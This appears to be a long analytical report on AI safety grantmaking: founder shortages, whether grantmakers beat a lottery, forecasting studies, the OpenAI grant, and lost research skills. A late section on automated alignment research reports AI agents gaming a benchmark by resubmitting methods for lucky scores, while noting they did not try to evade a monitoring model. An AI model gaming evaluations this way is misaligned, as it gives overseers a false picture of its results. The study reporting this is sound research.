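Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, argues in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) that researchers in AI safety get more status and often more pay than founders, so people who might have started organisations become researchers instead. He also blames funders, who he says have sometimes deliberately slowed the growth of new organisations. Kidd admits that as a founder he has a conflict of interest.

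One critic replied that encouraging young people to start an organisation "in AI safety" will usually produce a company that sells training environments to the big AI developers and probably makes things worse. Kidd knew of two such companies that had come out of the field, and about 150 organisations that he thought were helping. The critic expected many more such companies, since selling training environments had only recently become very profitable.

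*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found no solid evidence that the field has too few founders. Its author guesses that the field could use more, but says there may already be enough potential founders and too little support for them. The review relies heavily on posts by Coefficient's grantmakers for its claims about grantmaking, so it doesn't independently confirm a shortage of grantmakers.

Funders' actions may be better evidence. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, launched in 2026, is a public call for people, especially staff at leading AI companies, to start ambitious AI safety projects. A funder with over $1 billion to commit this year wouldn't need to advertise for founders if enough good ones were already applying. Someone who could lead a strong new organisation should therefore take that option at least as seriously as a grantmaking job. The main risk used to be failing to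 raise money, which is now much less likely for projects that Coefficient likes.

### Taking people from other safety work

When a grant pays for someone who would otherwise have done other safety work, it adds only the difference between the two jobs. This is why the leverage formula includes s, the share of the funded work that is new to the field.

Suppose a grant lets a new organisation employ 20 people. Ten of them leave safety jobs in which they did three-quarters as much good, so each adds a quarter of a person-year per year. The other ten come from outside the field and each add a full person-year. The field therefore gains 12.5 person-years a year from 20 staff, which makes s about 0.63. The field recovers some of the loss if the old employers find replacements, which is fairly easy for junior researchers but not for people who can lead a team.

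Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, of $160 million, went to a new alignment organisation founded by people who already worked in the field. *Resolution (fka Sequent)* introduces the seven founders. Geoffrey Irving was chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute, and two others came from its alignment team, which had run a £30 million research programme. The other four came from Timaeus, an alignment research group. More researchers from both places joined them.

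Resolution's founders may well do more together, with a large budget for computing power, than they did apart. According to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Resolution is also recruiting theorists, engineers and operations staff. Some of them may be new to AI safety. But it would be a mistake to credit the grant with all of the founders' output, because most of them would have worked on alignment anyway.

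Hiring grantmakers has the same drawback. An AI governance grantmaker interviewed for *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* said that moving an impactful senior person into grantmaking usually means giving up a huge amount of other work, possibly more than the move is worth. Coefficient recently hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington. As a policy writer, he had proposed a new way to fund science, which inspired a billion-dollar programme at the US National Science Foundation, according to the think tank that published the proposal. He may do even better as a grantmaker, but his policy writing set a high standard.

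Grants that bring in new people avoid most of this drawback. In AI safety this is called capacity building, and it includes university groups, fellowships, workshops and career advice. The basic argument is that persuading one equally talented friend to spend a career on AI safety roughly doubles your lifetime contribution.

Career choices seem to respond to this sort of work. In 2023 Coefficient's capacity-building team surveyed a few hundred people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. It asked them to name, without prompts, the four biggest influences on their careers. Sixty per cent named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding, and a quarter named a university group.

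The survey is limited because the team was evaluating its own grants and asked people who had already entered the field or were likely to. Some of them would have entered without a university group, perhaps a year or two later. Even so, a student who joins AI safety usually has no safety job to leave, so s should be much higher for a grant to a university group than for one that pays to hire staff from an existing research group.

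New people can also relieve the shortage of founders. About 10% of MATS's pre-2025 alumni have founded an AI safety organisation, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*. Apollo Research, for example, grew out of the programme.

The benefits are easy to exaggerate, though. A commenter on Kidd's post argued that newcomers tend to drift towards easy problems that won't matter, and that MATS had dropped nearly all the mentors who worked on the hard ones. Another said expanding the field mostly supplies staff to AI companies. Kidd disagrees with both, and the dispute is about which research is useful. Anyone who thinks most current safety research achieves little should also place little value on grants that train more people to do it, even when every trainee is new to the field.

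### Splitting the grantmaker's job

Kim thinks part of the shortage comes from asking one person to do too much. Somebody has to work out what the field needs, turn that into a plan, and find a person to carry it out. An applicant to an ordinary grant programme has to do the first two and then convince the funder that they should carry out the plan. In active grantmaking, an already busy grantmaker does all three, and can only recruit people they know or can find.

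Her solution is for funders to hire full-time strategists to decide which projects are needed, publish detailed plans, and invite people to apply to run them. The grantmaker would then only have to judge whether the applicant could carry out the plan. Coefficient has moved partway towards this by having a team work out what it should do if AI transforms the world within a few years.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, has been trying a version of Kim's idea with its Launch Sequence. Anyone can submit a project idea of 200 to 400 words, even if they don't want to run the project. If someone else turns the idea into a plan that IFP publishes, the person who suggested the idea gets $1,000. Whoever writes a full plan gets $10,000 and spends 8 to 14 weeks developing it with IFP's editors and outside experts. IFP then introduces the writer to funders and helps look for someone to lead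 the project.

The first 16 plans, from 2025, included Watney's and had some success. Herbie Bradley, who proposed using AI to remove a common type of security flaw from open-source software, received grants to explore founding a nonprofit to do it. IFP says many of the other authors are continuing to build their own solutions, at places such as RAND and the US defence research agency DARPA. That is good for the projects, but it doesn't show whether someone can make a stranger's plan work.

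The newer, open version has produced less so far. IFP's *The Launch Sequence* (2025) includes one plan dated after the January 2026 call, on getting precision medicines to the right cells. More than half of the collection is about speeding up science, so only part of it helps with a shortage of safety projects.

Atlas Computing, a nonprofit run by Evan Miyazono, wants to make this planning a full-time job. It is recruiting "field strategists" to find problems that no existing organisation is responsible for. In an update to its supporters, Atlas said it would list neglected problems related to powerful AI, along with possible solutions and the skills each one needs, so that specialists could start work on them. A solution could be a company, a nonprofit, a policy or a project inside an AI lab.

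Buhl's objection applies to both schemes, since a founder who answers an advert may not understand or care about the plan as much as the person who wrote it. Muehlhauser's team deals with this by reshaping each project around the founder's strengths and views. That seems sensible, but the grantmaker then has to assess the plan again, so Kim's division of labour would probably save less time than she hopes.

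Kim observes that the people who best understand what the field lacks usually have important jobs already and rarely want to leave them. That makes them hard to hire, but IFP's call for pitches could still help, because a researcher can send in 400 words and go on doing research.

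## How well grantmakers can tell good grants from bad

Discernment is the ability to pick proposals that turn out better than those a simpler rule would pick. The estimates so far assume that a good grantmaker makes the money about 10% more effective than a replacement would, but nobody seems to have measured this in AI safety.

The simplest way to choose grants is by lottery. An assistant removes the applications that are incoherent, dishonest or outside the funder's field, and the funder draws lots among the rest. Suppose this leaves 50 plausible proposals, five of which would succeed, and the funder can afford ten. The lottery would fund one success on average. A grantmaker who investigates carefully and picks one success has done no better than the lottery, while one who picks two has doubled what the money achieves. Some science funders use lotteries, including New Zealand's Health Research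 Council, which has awarded some grants this way for more than a decade.

A rule that uses a little information, such as funding people who have already done similar work, is harder to beat. Someone can check an applicant's past work in minutes, so a grantmaker who spends days on each proposal should do clearly better than the rule.

Both comparisons cover only the choice between proposals that already exist. Jake Mendel's encouragement turned a $10,000 request into the plan that became Theorem, and a lottery among the original proposals could not have picked that plan.

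### Why grantmakers get little feedback

Grants take years to produce results. A fellowship may train someone who influences a law five years later, and by then it is hard to say how much the fellowship mattered. Work meant to prevent a catastrophe is even harder to judge, since a year without a catastrophe looks much the same whether or not the grant helped.

Funders also rarely follow the projects they turned down, so a grantmaker can see that a funded project failed but usually doesn't find out that a rejected one would have done well.

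Grantees have reasons to please their grantmakers. One grantmaker told 80,000 Hours that positive feedback can be hard to believe because you don't know how much of it comes from your power over people's funding. Applicants may also treat a passing suggestion as a condition of the grant. If they follow it and later call it excellent advice, the grantmaker still learns very little about whether the advice was good.

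A few large successes can account for most of a portfolio's value. If one grant in 50 matters more than the other 49 combined, a grantmaker can spend years funding projects that look useful without knowing whether their judgement is any good.

Funders could get some of the missing evidence by drawing lots among the proposals closest to the funding line and checking on both the winners and the losers three years later. They would lose little expected value, because they would be nearly indifferent between those proposals. No AI safety funder appears to have published such a comparison.

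### Telling skill from luck

Suppose an ordinary grantmaker has a major success with one grant in twenty, and a skilled one with one in ten. Over 20 grants, the ordinary grantmaker would average one major success and the skilled one would average two. But the ordinary grantmaker has a 26% chance of getting two or more, and the skilled one has a 39% chance of getting one or none.

The table shows what happens if a funder sets a pass mark that at most 5% of ordinary grantmakers would reach by luck.

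| Grants made | Successes needed to pass | Ordinary grantmakers who pass | Skilled grantmakers who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 2% | 13% |
| 50 | 6 | 4% | 38% |
| 150 | 13 | 4% | 75% |

Even after 150 grants, the test misses a quarter of skilled grantmakers. Coefficient's technical team made about 70 grants per investigator in 2025, so an investigator there could make 150 in a little over two years, but would then have to wait for the results. At a funder that makes 15 grants per person a year, making 150 would take a decade. And if the profession consisted of 40 ordinary grantmakers, one or two would pass by luck and could easily become the people everyone asks for advice.

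The calculation is also optimistic because it assumes that grants succeed or fail independently. If a grantmaker backs ten projects based on the same research idea, they may all fail together, so the ten results provide little more information than one.

Doubling the success rate would be a far larger improvement than the 10% in the earlier estimates. But a grantmaker could have twice a colleague's success rate for years without either of them being able to prove it.

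### Forecasts at Open Philanthropy

A funder can learn faster from predictions than from successes, since a grantmaker can make several predictions about one grant and most can be checked within a few years. Open Philanthropy's grant recommendation form has an optional section for predictions. One grantmaker gave a 70% chance that a grantee would have staff in at least two European countries besides the UK by the start of 2018.

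In *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, Prieto (2022) analysed these forecasts across all of the funder's causes, including farm animal welfare. Staff had made 2,850 forecasts by March 2022. Of the 1,345 that were ready to score, they had marked 382 as true and 361 as false.

The forecasts were fairly well calibrated, meaning that events given a 60% chance happened roughly 60% of the time. The clear exception was events given more than a 90% chance, which happened only slightly more than half the time, but there were just eight of them. Prieto later ran further checks that also pointed to overconfidence, though he called one of them weak evidence and wasn't sure how much weight another deserved.

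Calibration alone isn't enough to choose well. If half of all projects reach their milestones, someone who says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated and can't tell any two projects apart. The Brier score also measures that second ability. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counted as 1 or 0:

**Brier score = average of (forecast − result)²**

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Open Philanthropy's staff scored 0.217. Untrained first-year participants in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, got about 0.21, though on different questions.

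Resolution, the part of the score that measures how well the forecasts separated events that happened from those that didn't, was 0.037 out of a possible 0.25. A forecaster would get the same resolution by sorting events into two equal groups, one in which 69% came true and one in which 31% did. Sorting that well is useful but still leaves many mistakes. Luke Muehlhauser suggested that staff could do better by researching each forecast more, since they made most forecasts in seconds or minutes.

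The study is admirably open, but it is a weak test of whether grantmakers can tell good grants from bad. The person who made a prediction usually also scored it, and may have scored it generously. The database included only predictions about approved grants, so the study could not compare them with rejected ones. Many predictions were about milestones, such as hiring an analyst, which a project can reach without doing much good. Others were about whether Open Philanthropy would want to renew the grant, which partly tests how well grantmakers can predict their own opinions.

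### What became of 23 grants

In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) reviewed the results of grants from the fund's November 2018 and April 2019 rounds, after the grantees had had at least two years to produce something. The fund had chosen the April 2019 grants through independent votes and discussion, according to its report *April 2019* (2019).

Sempere searched for each grantee on Google and two forums and compared what he found with what the fund seemed to have expected. He left out five grants because of possible conflicts of interest.

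| Result | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Better than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Worse than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Unsuccessful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Too little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants, which received about 40% of the money, met or beat expectations. Six others had unknown outcomes, so the success rate was between 48% (if all six failed) and 74% (if all six succeeded). Sempere at first assumed that projects with no visible output had failed, but when he followed up on some, he found work that was unpublished or hard to locate.

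One success was a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment. His videos had averaged about 20,000 views before the grant, and the nine he made in the next two years averaged 107,000. But Sempere points out that views matter less than whether the videos produce researchers or donors, which he couldn't measure. He judged a $50,000 grant to a community centre in Moscow partly from the organiser's own account of it.

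This was one person's quick review, and it can't show whether the fund chose better than a lottery would have, because the rejected applicants might have done just as well. A rating of "as expected" is also easy to earn when expectations are low. Sempere found the results disappointing at first, but thought they might reflect the right amount of risk.

His most useful observation is that grantees who had already done the kind of work they applied to do seemed to do significantly better. A grantmaker has to choose better than a simple rule like funding only these applicants, but that rule would also turn away newcomers, including some of the people who most need a grant to get started.

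### Science panels and venture capital

Science funders have much more data. At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), panels of scientists score applications. Danielle Li and Leila Agha's *Big Names or Big Ideas* (2015) compared the scores of more than 130,000 funded grants with what the researchers went on to produce. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 7% fewer publications, 15% fewer citations and 19% fewer high-impact publications. Li and Agha still found this relationship after controlling for the applicant's record and institution, so the panels seemed to know something that a rule based on past success would have missed.

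A year later, Ferric Fang, Anthony Bowen and Arturo Casadevall reanalysed the 102,740 grants that had scored in the best 20%. In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, they found that within this group the scores were poor at separating productive grants from unproductive ones. The two results are compatible, because a panel may be able to tell a strong application from a mediocre one but struggle to choose between two strong ones. A funder that can support only one applicant in ten has to choose between strong applications.

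Reviewers also disagree with each other. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018), Elizabeth Pier and colleagues describe a simulated NIH review in which 43 reviewers assessed 25 applications, with several reviewers assigned to each. Their ratings of the same application were no more alike than their ratings of different ones. All 25 applications had eventually won funding, some after revision, so the study left out the bad applications that reviewers would probably have agreed about.

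AI safety grantmakers might do better than these panels because they can interview applicants, call their former colleagues and change the plan. They might also do worse, because medical researchers work in mature fields and can at least count citations. I expect the general pattern to carry over, with grantmakers reasonably good at rejecting weak proposals but much less reliable at judging those near the funding line.

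A venture capital firm's good track record may not reflect skill at picking companies. Firms whose early investments do well tend to keep doing well, and Ramana Nanda, Sampsa Samila and Olav Sorenson examined why in *The persistent effect of initial success* (2020). Each additional stock market listing among a firm's first ten investments predicted a listing rate up to 8% higher on its later ones, although the effect faded with time. Much of the early success came from investing in the right places at the right times, but the firms didn't keep doing this. Their early success seems to have helped them later by giving them access to better deals.

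Large funders have a similar advantage. Founders take their best ideas to Coefficient because it has the most money, so a grantmaker there could build an impressive portfolio with only average judgement. The next person in the job would have much of the same advantage.

### Safety researchers judging proposals

The closest test of judgement in AI safety itself is an August 2026 study by Baig, Joren and Benton, in *TASTE*. They asked ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience to judge 135 research proposals written by an AI model. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and recorded their confidence. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and could change their scores.

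Before discussion, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Discussion didn't raise overall agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement was higher, at 68%, only in the 65 of 353 comparisons where a researcher was strongly confident in their judgement after discussion.

For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a strongly confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. They estimate that other researchers would agree with these choices 77% of the time. This estimate covers only pairs selected because the difference seemed clear, which it doesn't for marginal grants. It also measures agreement, and ten people from two neighbouring institutions could share the same mistaken view of what will work.

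In the recorded discussions, 17% of disagreements arose because one researcher had misread the proposal, and 9% because one didn't know about relevant earlier work. A careful grantmaker could avoid many of those errors. But 23% came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, and 21% from different views on how much weight to give importance, tractability and novelty. More reading might not settle these disagreements.

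A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion. Nobody has run the same test on grantmakers, but they usually take longer and can question the applicant, so 53% is probably too pessimistic for them.

### Could AI do the judging?

If AI models could judge proposals well, funders would need fewer grantmakers. On the 92 pairs, the best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researchers' choices 60% of the time, and chance could explain every other model's score. Some models changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points when the two proposals swapped places. They also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to.

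In Baig and colleagues' tests, newer models didn't do steadily better than older ones. More reasoning helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at low effort and 60% at maximum effort. The tests used only 92 pairs, so small differences between models mean little, but there is no sign of the rapid progress AI has made elsewhere.

The results for designing experiments are very different. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured how efficiently models used computing power to solve eight fixed research problems. The best model, Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing power as the best human expert to reach the same score. In political science, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading researcher had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

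Grantmakers spend a lot of their time deciding which questions deserve money, and this is where the models are weakest. They can still use AI to look for earlier work, check a budget or find a flaw in an experiment. Letting AI make the final choice would be hard to justify on these results, but they also don't show that a human grantmaker would choose the projects that turn out best.

### Should funders use written scores?

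Some critics think AI safety funders judge badly because their methods are too informal. They want funders to publish criteria, assign points to each, and score every application. Many other grant programmes work this way. In parts of the US, for example, homelessness programmes have earned points for measurable results such as providing as many apartments as they promised.

The critics argue that without written criteria, grantmakers may unknowingly favour people and projects that feel familiar. Staff who come from research, for example, may find research proposals easier to appreciate than political campaigns. Applicants also can't aim for a standard they haven't seen, or learn from a vague rejection what to change. Some of these critics are applicants whom the funders rejected, so they have a grievance but also know first-hand how little explanation the funders gave.

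Funders use some formal methods to assess applications. Coefficient has published criteria for AI governance proposals, including the applicant's track record and awareness of risks, but weighs them "holistically". The Long-Term Future Fund has used a system in which a principal investigator scored each application from −5 to +5, other fund managers could add scores, and the average had to pass a threshold. However, it's impossible to tell from a single number which qualities earned it.

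Grantmakers have replied that they can't estimate cost-effectiveness well enough for precise scores to mean much, and that applicants would game the scores. For example, if a funder counts meetings with congressional staff, a campaign group can arrange hundreds of useless ones. The critics answer that funders can also score the quality of the meetings, and can overrule the total score as long as they write down why.

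Evidence from elsewhere suggests that a scoring system alone won't produce agreement. The reviewers in Pier's study all had the same instructions but still disagreed about how to turn a given set of strengths and weaknesses into a number. The researchers in the TASTE study also had a rubric.

But scores let funders learn from their past decisions. Li and Agha could test the NIH's panels only because the panels had recorded a score for every grant. An AI safety funder that scored all its applications, including the ones it rejected, could find out in five years which of its criteria had predicted how grants turned out. That seems a better reason to record scores than hoping they will improve next month's decisions.

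### Do grantmakers understand the research?

Other critics accept informal judgement but doubt that the people exercising it know enough. A commenter on *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* had criticised the funder in an earlier post and then had three calls with it. The commenter concluded that Coefficient was capable of funding work on the hardest parts of alignment, but mostly didn't because most of its grantmakers lacked detailed technical models of the problem. (Mendel was among the partial exceptions.)

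The commenter thought grantmakers had trouble learning because most people who talk to them want money for something specific. The specialists with the missing knowledge are also often bad at explaining the point of view of people who prefer practical experiments, so grantmakers may underrate them. The commenter guessed that one grantmaker who understood both sides might double the amount of very well-directed money.

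A colleague of Mendel's partly confirmed the criticism in a reply to the same post, writing that Mendel had better discernment in interpretability and theory than the colleague did. To make the most of its specialists, Coefficient often has Mendel assess the research on large grants while a generalist looks at matters such as the board. Ajeya Cotra, who has made technical safety grants there, has argued for deeper investigation.

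Technical knowledge surely helps a grantmaker spot misreadings and repeated work. It may not settle the larger disputes, because experts disagree about which problems are the hard ones. A funder that wants to hire someone who "deeply gets it", in the commenter's phrase, first has to decide which experts are right. It could hire specialists who disagree and give each a budget, so that at least not every grant would depend on the same mistaken theory.

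### The grant to OpenAI

In 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million over three years for OpenAI, then a nonprofit research lab. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board as part of the agreement. People in AI safety have argued about the grant ever since.

Open Philanthropy said at the time that it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership. OpenAI already had wealthy backers, and a board seat offered some influence over its approach to safety and governance. If OpenAI was going to become important anyway, it was better to have a board member who worried about catastrophe. In those years, OpenAI's safety researchers also did influential early work on training AI systems from human feedback.

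Critics reply that the grant gave money and respectability to a company that later sped up the race to build powerful AI. Training from human feedback made models safer in some ways, but it also helped make ChatGPT a commercial success. The influence also proved fragile. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, joined the board in 2021 and was one of the directors who removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. Altman returned within days, and Toner left the board.

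Karnofsky also had close personal ties to OpenAI researchers, which Open Philanthropy disclosed. The ties may have helped him understand the lab, but they made it harder to be sure that he would have made the same decision about strangers.

The grant money probably made little difference to OpenAI's growth, because OpenAI could raise so much elsewhere. The board seat may have mattered more, for better or worse. The case for the grant was reasonable given what people knew in 2017, but a funder worried about dangerous AI should have a higher bar for helping to build a leading AI lab than for most other projects, because the possible harm is so much larger than the grant. Forecasting ordinary milestones would not have helped either, since OpenAI exceeded almost any growth milestone a grantmaker could have set.

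### If a lottery would do as well

If grantmakers choose no better than a lottery among plausible proposals, the leverage argument can no longer count any benefit from choosing well. The estimate for a grantmaker who moves $20 million then falls from 3.5 to 2.8 in the favourable case and from 0.14 to 0.04 in the unfavourable one, while the estimate for direct work stays at 0.7. Most of the favourable estimate remains because it comes from funding projects with money that would otherwise have sat unspent, and even randomly chosen projects have some value.

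A grantmaker who would certainly be replaced, though, would contribute only through advice and new proposals, because the replacement would move the same money to projects that were just as good. A funder that believed its staff couldn't tell good proposals from bad should also stop hiring people to judge them and choose grants by lottery. As long as it relies on staff to judge proposals, an extra grantmaker can still help it give out more money.

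Harmful grants can change the result much more. Suppose a tenth of the funded work is harmful, and a harmful year does five times as much damage as a good year does good. In ten years of work, the one harmful year cancels five of the nine good ones, leaving a net gain of four. The favourable score of 2.8 falls to about 1.1, which still beats direct work. The two careers tie if a harmful year does six and a half times as much damage as a good year does good, and the portfolio has no net value if it does nine times as much.

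Even this may be too favorable to grantmaking. Other funders should be more likely to turn down a harmful project than a good one, so more of the harm depends on the one grantmaker who says yes. If half of the good work would have found money elsewhere but none of the harmful work would have, the two careers tie when the damage is only about three times as large. Direct workers can also do harm, which would lower the score that grantmaking has to beat.

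By the same arithmetic, grantmakers can also add value by avoiding harmful projects. In the example where harm counts five times, a grantmaker who replaces half of the harmful work with good work raises the net gain from four years in ten to seven, a 75% improvement. This doesn't require a talent for spotting the next MATS. But none of these studies tested whether grantmakers can recognise harmful projects in advance, and people still disagree about the OpenAI grant nine years later.

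## Loss of hands-on skills and later career options

The estimates so far compare one year of grantmaking with one year of direct work, but a job also affects a person's career capital, meaning the skills, knowledge, contacts and reputation that help them in later jobs. Researchers who become grantmakers may lose some of it, because their technical skill fades without use, their knowledge of the field goes out of date, and their public record stops growing.

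### What grantmakers say they lose

In *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving*, Jake Mendel writes that he still spends a decent fraction of his time on technical questions, mostly by talking to leading researchers, but also by reading papers and arguing about AI safety at conferences. He has less time for low-level detail than he did as a researcher, though he finds that high-level strategy can "scratch much of the same itch."

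These conversations probably help Mendel maintain his sense of which research agendas are promising, but are less likely to maintain his ability to write a proof or work out why an experiment failed, which takes practice. He had also been in the job for only about a year when he wrote this, and he was recruiting. A generalist at Coefficient would probably do less technical work than he does.

A grantmaker's knowledge of the field can also suffer. One grantmaker on Coefficient's AI governance team, who otherwise recommends working there, warned that a grantmaker's views may "stagnate". There is always another grant to investigate, so grantmakers struggle to follow the latest research as closely as researchers do.

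A grantmaker mainly loses depth in their old specialty, but learns about more subjects. 80,000 Hours reports that Julian Hazell had to learn quickly about hiring problems in the European Union, American tort law, and what stops AI companies from tracking what their models do once customers are using them. A researcher who works on one method for two years can easily fall behind on other subjects.

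The gap in a grantmaker's publication record may be the hardest loss to reverse. Much of a grantmaker's best work consists of private discussions and sensitive research that they can't publish, so peers can't see it. One grantmaker told 80,000 Hours that much of the good work in the job earns no recognition from other people. Mendel doesn't expect to be an author on any papers in the foreseeable future. A researcher who returns after two years of grantmaking can catch up on the reading in a few months, but will still lack the papers they would have published. Researchers at AI companies have a milder version of this problem, since their employers may keep some of their results secret.

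It is also unclear what a grantmaker does next, because AI safety grantmaking is a new profession and the only established next step is promotion at the same funder. 80,000 Hours says in its general career review that contacts from grantmaking can lead to direct work, government or policy, but warns in its 2026 review that the career capital may not transfer outside AI safety. Both could be right, since a former grantmaker should be attractive to a safety nonprofit, as Ajeya Cotra's move from Open Philanthropy to METR suggests, but may struggle to explain the job to an ordinary software company.

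### What they say they gain

Alex Lawsen of Coefficient told 80,000 Hours that a board member sees the inner workings of one organisation, while a grantmaker might see ten at once. His colleague Catherine Brewer enjoys meeting senior researchers and policy experts who have no public profile and would otherwise be hard to reach. Mendel thinks the job has made him more ambitious and more willing to act on his own initiative.

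This could be excellent preparation for founding an organisation. Grantmakers see which plans fail and why, and several told 80,000 Hours that they keep noticing gaps they could fill themselves if they were willing to change jobs. (They found this stressful, but it is useful information for someone who plans to leave.)

A grantmaker's contacts may be worth less than they seem, because people have a reason to return the calls of someone who controls money, and some of those relationships will weaken when the job ends. Grantmakers also say they get better at judging people. The job does give them practice at this, but little feedback. Someone who hires and manages a small team may learn faster, since a bad hire usually becomes obvious within months.

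### Scientists who become temporary funders

Government science agencies have long recruited active researchers as temporary grantmakers. DARPA usually hires its program managers for three to five years. The US National Science Foundation borrows many of its program officers from universities for up to four years, after which most are expected back at their old jobs.

The agencies evidently think people with recent experience make good funders, and many scientists are willing to risk a break from research. But the comparison is weak evidence about AI safety. A professor on loan to the National Science Foundation normally has a post to return to, and may have a laboratory where students keep producing papers. An AI safety researcher who leaves a nonprofit for a funder usually has neither. Scientists who expect a break to ruin their research can also decline to serve, so the ones who return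 successfully may not be typical.

Psychologists who study skill loss in general find that people tend to lose more the longer they go without practice, but usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it. Much of this research tests people on tasks they have only recently learned, so it may exaggerate the loss for someone with ten years of experience. Nobody seems to have tested this directly by comparing safety researchers who spent time as grantmakers with similar researchers who didn't. The sample would be tiny, since there are perhaps 30 to 60 full-time AI safety grantmakers in the world.

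As a rough calculation, suppose a researcher spends two years as a grantmaker, then returns to research and loses three months of output while catching up. The earlier estimates scored a year of direct work at 0.7, so the loss is about 0.18, or 0.09 for each year of grantmaking. In the middle case, grantmaking did better if there was more than about a 15% chance that the post would otherwise have stayed empty. The loss raises that threshold to about 22%, or to 40% if the researcher loses a full year of output. In the favourable and unfavourable cases, the loss doesn't change which career does better.

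### AI agents that do alignment research

This calculation assumes that the researcher's old skills will still be useful in two years, which is doubtful for some of them. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported that AI agents had found better fixes for certain faults in AI models than experienced researchers had proposed.

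The study, carried out mostly at Anthropic, covered ten faults, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote the code, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes and tested it on three to five public tests. The agents could read each other's results and try again.

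For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours on an idea for one of the faults. They produced 30 ideas covering seven of the ten. The agents found a method that beat the best human idea on all seven, taking an average of 6.4 hours. At $4 an hour for each agent, this cost about $130, excluding the specialised chips. Eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200.

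Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The researchers submitted one idea and never saw how it performed, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The scoring also made it hard to succeed on the first try, because a method had to improve results on every test or it scored zero overall. An agent could see which test had failed and fix the problem, and the researchers would surely have scored better if they could have done the same.

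Chen and colleagues also found, more worryingly for human researchers, that human ideas gave the agents no advantage. They started 30 new runs from the researchers' ideas and let the agents repeatedly test and improve them. These runs did no better than 30 in which the agents chose their own direction.

The improvements carried over to a test the agents had never seen, where the leading method beat the untrained model on all ten faults. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In a separate experiment, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours working on an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, and raised its score on an audit of the ten faults to 65%. The released version, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

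All of this research was on problems that people had already defined and found a way to measure. The study offers little evidence about faults that nobody has noticed, or about how to supervise an AI system whose work people can't check. The agents also cheated in 2.4% of their 1,601 attempts, usually by resubmitting the same method to try for a higher score by chance. Another AI model caught these attempts, but Chen and colleagues warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

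### How quickly AI is improving at research

METR, the nonprofit that Cotra joined, measures AI progress with time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model can complete half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best models had time horizons of about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

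If that rate continued for the two years someone might spend as a grantmaker, time horizons would grow about a hundredfold. The trend seems fairly solid, though the exact horizons are less certain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but one plausible kind of error could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

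A bigger doubt is whether the tasks resemble real research. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts based on METR's measurements with data from inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the forecast task lengths were 33 times too long for OpenAI's work and 41 times too long for Google's. If the doubling rate were the same in real work, a factor of 33 would mean a delay of about 18 months. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal figure was growing much more slowly than forecast, so the delay could be considerably longer.

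METR's main estimate is also that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the range is wide, from about 1.3 to 3 times as fast. AI's own contribution to the research probably accounts for most of the acceleration (summarised in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative (METR, 2026, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*).

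### Which skills will last?

The skills of writing code and adjusting a training method until a score improves seem likely to lose their value soonest. A researcher who mainly does this kind of work loses less by letting those skills fade for two years, because AI may be doing most of the work by the time they return.

Judgement about what to study or measure may last longer. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that developers can train a model on thousands of automatically marked coding problems, but it may take years to learn whether a new research direction was good. Baig, Joren and Benton found that AI models also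 did poorly at choosing between safety research proposals.

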